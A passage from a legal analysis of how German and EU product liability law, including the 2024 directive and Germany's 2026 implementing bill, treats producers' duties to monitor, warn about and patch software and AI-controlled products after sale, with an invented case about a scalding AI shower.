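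This objection is stronger against the experts' proposals on strict liability than against finding 17(b). As the German cases show, a duty of care adapts to the product, but this leaves producers with uncertainty similar to what the critics wanted to avoid.

The critics also doubted that better access to evidence would help most injured people, because finding and interpreting the relevant part of the logs usually requires a paid expert. A producer could hand over the data, avoid the reversed burden of proof and still face few small claims. Bertolini and Episcopo suggested relieving the injured person of having to prove the defect and its causal link to the harm, and letting the producer contest both. Koch and colleagues were more cautious, because whoever bears the burden of proving causation often loses. They preferred milder measures where possible, and suggested that producers of mass-market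 goods could disclose their claims histories so that injured people can look for patterns. This suits a monitoring duty particularly well, since a series of similar complaints is also good evidence that the producer should have noticed the danger.

The last objection concerns the number of possible defendants. The experts proposed strict liability for the operators of some technologies, on top of the producer's liability. After a crash involving an autonomous car, the injured person might therefore have to choose between the producer, the company providing continuous support, the owner and the driver. Bertolini and Episcopo wanted the law to identify one party against whom everyone can claim first. The experts would place strict liability on the operator with more control over the risk, and said the legislator should ideally specify who that is. They also proposed joint liability for firms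 that supply parts of one technological unit under contracts with each other. Bertolini and Episcopo accepted that joint liability could simplify matters, but feared that people would still sue the weaker party, such as the car's owner.

The critics have the better argument here, because the experts' answer leaves unclear how the operator's liability relates to the producer's. In the autopilot example, too, the airline and the producer could each blame the other for missing the same warning signs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) again argued for a single responsible party, this time an operator strictly liable for high-risk AI systems. People injured by such a system would then not need to prove that anyone had failed to monitor it.

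## From proposal to statute: missing updates as a ground of liability, 2020 to December 2026

The EU turned the Expert Group's proposal on missing updates into binding law and in one respect went further than the proposal. It did not adopt the Group's separate proposal for a fault-based duty to monitor. In Germany that duty still comes from section 823(1) BGB, so the existing observation duty applies alongside the new strict liability.

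### From Brussels to the Bundestag

The European Commission followed the experts' report with its own in February 2020, the *Bericht über die Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz, des Internets der Dinge*. It suggested revisiting the concept of putting into circulation, because products may change afterwards.

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to replace the 1985 directive on strict liability, and a second, the AI Liability Directive, on fault-based claims under national law. The second would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included failing to take immediate corrective action when a system did not meet the legal requirements. The presumption would have helped people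 who sue over a failure to respond to a danger, where causation is hard to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The other proposal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024, which member states had to implement by 9 December 2026. Germany's federal government chose to replace the country's 1989 Act altogether. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill it sent to the Bundestag on 25 February 2026, sets out the new rules and the official reasons for them. The legal affairs committee heard experts on 13 April, including Gerhard Wagner, who had argued that producers should supply patches, and Christiane Wendehorst, a member of the 2019 Expert Group.

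*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote for 8 October. The governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported the same week that the Bundestag had passed the Act. Section numbers and wording here follow the government bill. The promulgated Act may differ in detail because the committee issued a recommendation on the bill before the vote.

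### Software as a product, learning as part of a defect

Under section 2 of the bill, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. This includes AI systems, which the directive's recitals name as an example. It also includes apps, as Nicolas (2026) told consumers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* a week before the new rules took effect. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. A company that builds such software into its commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

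Under Section 7, a product must still offer the safety that people may expect, and now also the safety that the law requires. Courts must now consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects the product. Designing a system that can develop dangerous behaviour counts towards a finding of defect. Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the product. The effects of using products together were already a concern in the Honda case.

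A warning does not by itself prevent a finding of defect, whereas under the observation duty an adequate warning may be all that the producer owes.

### How control moves the date of assessment

By default, section 8 keeps the old rule that a court judges a product by the safety expected when the producer placed it on the market. If the producer kept control of it after that, the court instead uses the day that control ended. If the producer still had control when the injury happened, the court uses the day of the injury.

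A producer has control of a product if it supplies updates or changes the product, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another firm. A company that has stopped supporting a device but could still send it a patch therefore remains in control.

The German government concludes that such a producer has an *Obliegenheit* to adapt the product to new safety requirements. This is weaker than a duty because nobody can sue to enforce it, but a party that neglects it loses a legal advantage. Here the producer loses defences it would otherwise have under section 9.

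One of these defences covers defects that probably did not exist when the producer placed the product on the market. A producer that still has control cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. So such a producer cannot escape liability by showing that its device was secure when sold and became insecure only when attackers found a new method.

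The development risk defence survives, but the date for assessing it also changes. The producer must show that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect by the time its control of the product ended, or by the day of the injury if it was still in control. The Bundesregierung concludes that a producer in control must keep following science and technology and correct defects that become recognisable later. This is almost what the apple-scab judgments required, except that the burden of proof now lies with the producer.

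A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the producer owes to the injured person, but an injured owner who failed to install an available safety update may receive less. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the producer disobeys. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks a logging function that safety law requires, a rule that resembles the Expert Group's proposal on missing logs.

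### Broader and narrower than finding 14

Finding 14 covered a missing safety update only if the producer was obliged to supply updates at the time. The directive has no such condition, so being able to supply the update is enough, even for a producer that sells only through shops.

The directive itself does not create an obligation to supply updates either, as the German government notes, citing recital 51. A producer may leave a product unpatched, but is liable if the missing patch makes the product defective and somebody is injured. As under the 1989 Act, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

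The directive is narrower than the experts' proposal on development risks. Finding 14 would have denied the producer the development-risk defence for defects that appeared while it controlled updates. Under the directive, the injured person bears the loss if nobody could have discovered the defect even by the day of the injury. Member states that already imposed liability for development risks in particular fields may keep it. Germany does so for genetically modified products but has no corresponding rule for AI. Where a system learns in unforeseen ways, denying the defence is the most important protection that the experts proposed and the legislators left out.

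Basing control on ability also makes it less tempting for producers to give up control early to escape liability (see finding 14), because a producer that announces the end of support keeps control as long as it can still send updates. A producer could try to dismantle its update system instead, and the bill leaves open whether courts should accept a deliberate loss of control. Even if they did, the producer would still be responsible for the product's condition on the last day of its control.

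### Objections to the control rule

The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected to the wording of section 9 of the bill. Article 11 of the directive removes the defence for later defects only if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. The bill requires control over the product and lists the possible causes, but does not repeat that the manufacturer must also control the cause. The Bundesrat feared that this would make manufacturers liable for more than the directive requires. The federal government replied that the bill already included the requirement by referring to section 8, and that repeating it could confuse the courts.

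The Bundesrat's argument is stronger. Suppose a thermostat's owner installs another firm's program without the manufacturer's agreement, and the program creates a defect. The manufacturer still controls the thermostat because it can update it, but it does not control the program. The bill, read literally, would deny the manufacturer the defence because the defect comes from software. German courts must interpret the Act in line with the directive as far as they can, which should prevent that result. The disagreement hardly affects missing updates, since a producer that can supply an update also controls whether it is supplied.

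Much of the control rule depends on the concept of consent, which industry criticised. Bitkom's *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the digital industry association's comment on the ministry's draft, objected that *Einverständnis* (agreement) is not a legal term and called for the directive's own words. The Bundesregierung kept the term because the German equivalents of "authorise" and "consent" apply only to legal transactions such as contracts. It added that making it technically possible to connect another firm's component, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component does not amount to agreement.

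Other objections concerned the reform as a whole. DIHK (2025), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of industry and commerce, complained that the ministry's draft extended liability further than EU law required and omitted procedural safeguards. BDI (2026), the industry federation, argued that the reform tilts a balanced system against industry and invites abusive claims, and called for courts to interpret the new rules narrowly.

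The German government expected only a moderate extra burden. It noted that the disclosure rules cover only evidence the producer already has and create no new duty to keep records. The reform also abolishes a €500 deductible for property damage and an €85 million cap for personal injury, but the government thought this would change little because courts already avoided both limits by applying section 823(1) BGB. Its assessment is persuasive on these limits but less so on the control rule, which exposes producers to claims they could previously defeat by showing that a product was safe when sold.

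### What the observation duty still covers

The new Act applies only to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1989 Act continues to govern older products, and an ordinary update does not bring them under the new Act. Only a substantial modification can do that, broadly a change that the producer's original risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new danger or increases the risk. Millions of connected devices will therefore stay under the old rules for years, and people injured by a danger that emerged after sale will still depend on the observation duty.

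Many products also have no updatable software, so their producer's control ends with the sale. If they become dangerous later, as in the apple-scab and Honda cases, only the observation duty can require a warning.

The Act protects only natural persons and does not cover property used exclusively for work, so the poultry farmer of 1968 would still have to sue in tort for her chickens. The Bundesregierung also mentions violations of personality rights and purely financial losses as areas where tort claims could arise. But section 823(1) BGB does not protect people against purely financial loss, so a claimant would need another provision, such as section 826 on intentional harm.

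Time limits leave another gap. A claim still normally expires after ten years, though the new Act allows 25 if an injury took a long time to show. An update restarts the period only if it substantially modifies the product. If a heating system runs for 20 years, someone injured in the second decade because of a missing patch would usually have only the tort claim, even if the producer could still have supplied the patch.

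The observation duty also applies before anyone is hurt. Tort law requires the producer to act on a danger once it becomes recognisable, while the Act provides compensation after an injury. The dispute over whether producers can be required to supply a patch therefore still matters, but less for new products. A producer that warns instead of patching may satisfy section 823(1) BGB and still be strictly liable under the Act, because a warning does not remove the defect.

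### Whether EU law leaves room for the older liability

The directive fully harmonises its field, so member states may not keep stricter or more lenient rules on the same matter. In April 2002 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the 1985 directive had the same effect. That directive prevented member states from keeping a competing general system of strict liability, but still allowed them to apply liability on a different basis, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects.

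The new directive preserves claims based on grounds other than a product defect. According to the German government, claims for fault-based producer liability qualify because they require a breach of a duty of care and fault. Section 21 of the bill therefore leaves them unaffected.

A chapter in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, a collection of essays on the directive, calls the case law's formal distinction between the two kinds of liability questionable. It considers whether fault should have an independent role, and whether courts should set stricter requirements for proving it. The concern is understandable in Germany, where the producer of a defective product has had to prove since the fowl-pest case that it was not at fault. If courts rarely accept such proof, they come close to imposing strict liability.

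The observation duty is more likely than the rest of producer liability to survive this objection. The injured person must prove the breach, and the claim concerns the producer's conduct after sale, so it can succeed even if the product had no defect on the date that counts under the Act.

The case for a separate tort claim is weaker for failure to patch than for failure to warn. The directive treats a missing safety update as a matter of defectiveness, so a tort claim for failing to patch overlaps far more with strict liability. If a German court doubted whether both claims could stand, it could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The problem does not arise for damage that the directive does not cover, such as harm to a company's machines, because full harmonisation applies only within the directive's scope.

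### An invented case: the scalding shower

Suppose a firm sells an AI-controlled shower that learns how warm each member of a household likes the water. In January 2028, service reports show that after long use some of the showers let the water get hot enough to scald. Nobody could have discovered this earlier. The firm can update every shower over the internet, but it issues neither a patch nor a warning. In June 2028, one of the showers scalds a guest.

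If the firm placed the shower on the market in 2025, the 1989 Act applies and the guest's claim under it fails. Either the fault was already in the design, and the development risk defence protects the firm, or it arose through learning after the sale, and the firm is not liable for it.

The guest can still rely on section 823(1) BGB. The firm had the reports and did nothing, so it breached even the minimum duty to warn. Causation is harder to prove, because a warning would have gone to the owner, who might have ignored it or forgotten to tell the guest. The claim could therefore depend on whether the firm also had a duty to patch, which is disputed. If it did, the guest could argue that an update sent to the shower would have prevented the injury whatever the owner did. There is a good case for such a duty, because the danger threatens people who never see the warning and only the firm can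 correct the code.

If the firm placed the shower on the market in 2027, the guest has a much easier claim under the new Act. The firm could still send updates in June 2028, so the court judges the shower by the safety expected on that day. By then the fault was discoverable, which rules out the development risk defence. The firm also cannot argue that the fault arose after sale, because the fault comes from software and a missing safety update. The court would probably presume a defect, since scalding water in normal use is an obvious malfunction. The guest does not have to prove that the firm knew of the reports or ought to have read them.

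If the water also ruined a laptop that the guest used only for work, the guest would still need tort law to claim for it, because the new Act would not cover it.

If the accident happened in November 2027, before anyone could have discovered the fault, the guest would lose under both regimes, whichever year the firm sold the shower. The firm would have breached no duty to respond, and the development risk defence would protect it from strict liability. Finding 14, as the experts worded it, would have made the firm liable.

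### Monitoring duties that regulators enforce

Two EU regulations require some producers to monitor or patch products even if nobody has been injured. Article 72 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their lifetime, which resembles active observation. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act has a much wider scope, covering connected products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates during a support period that normally lasts at least five years, an express duty to patch that the liability directive lacks. The Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026) reported in October that the interior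 committee had approved the German bill to implement it. Regulators enforce both regulations and can act before an accident, whereas the tort duty depends on injured people bringing claims. Section 20 of the liability bill links the regulations to such claims. If a claimant proves that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective.
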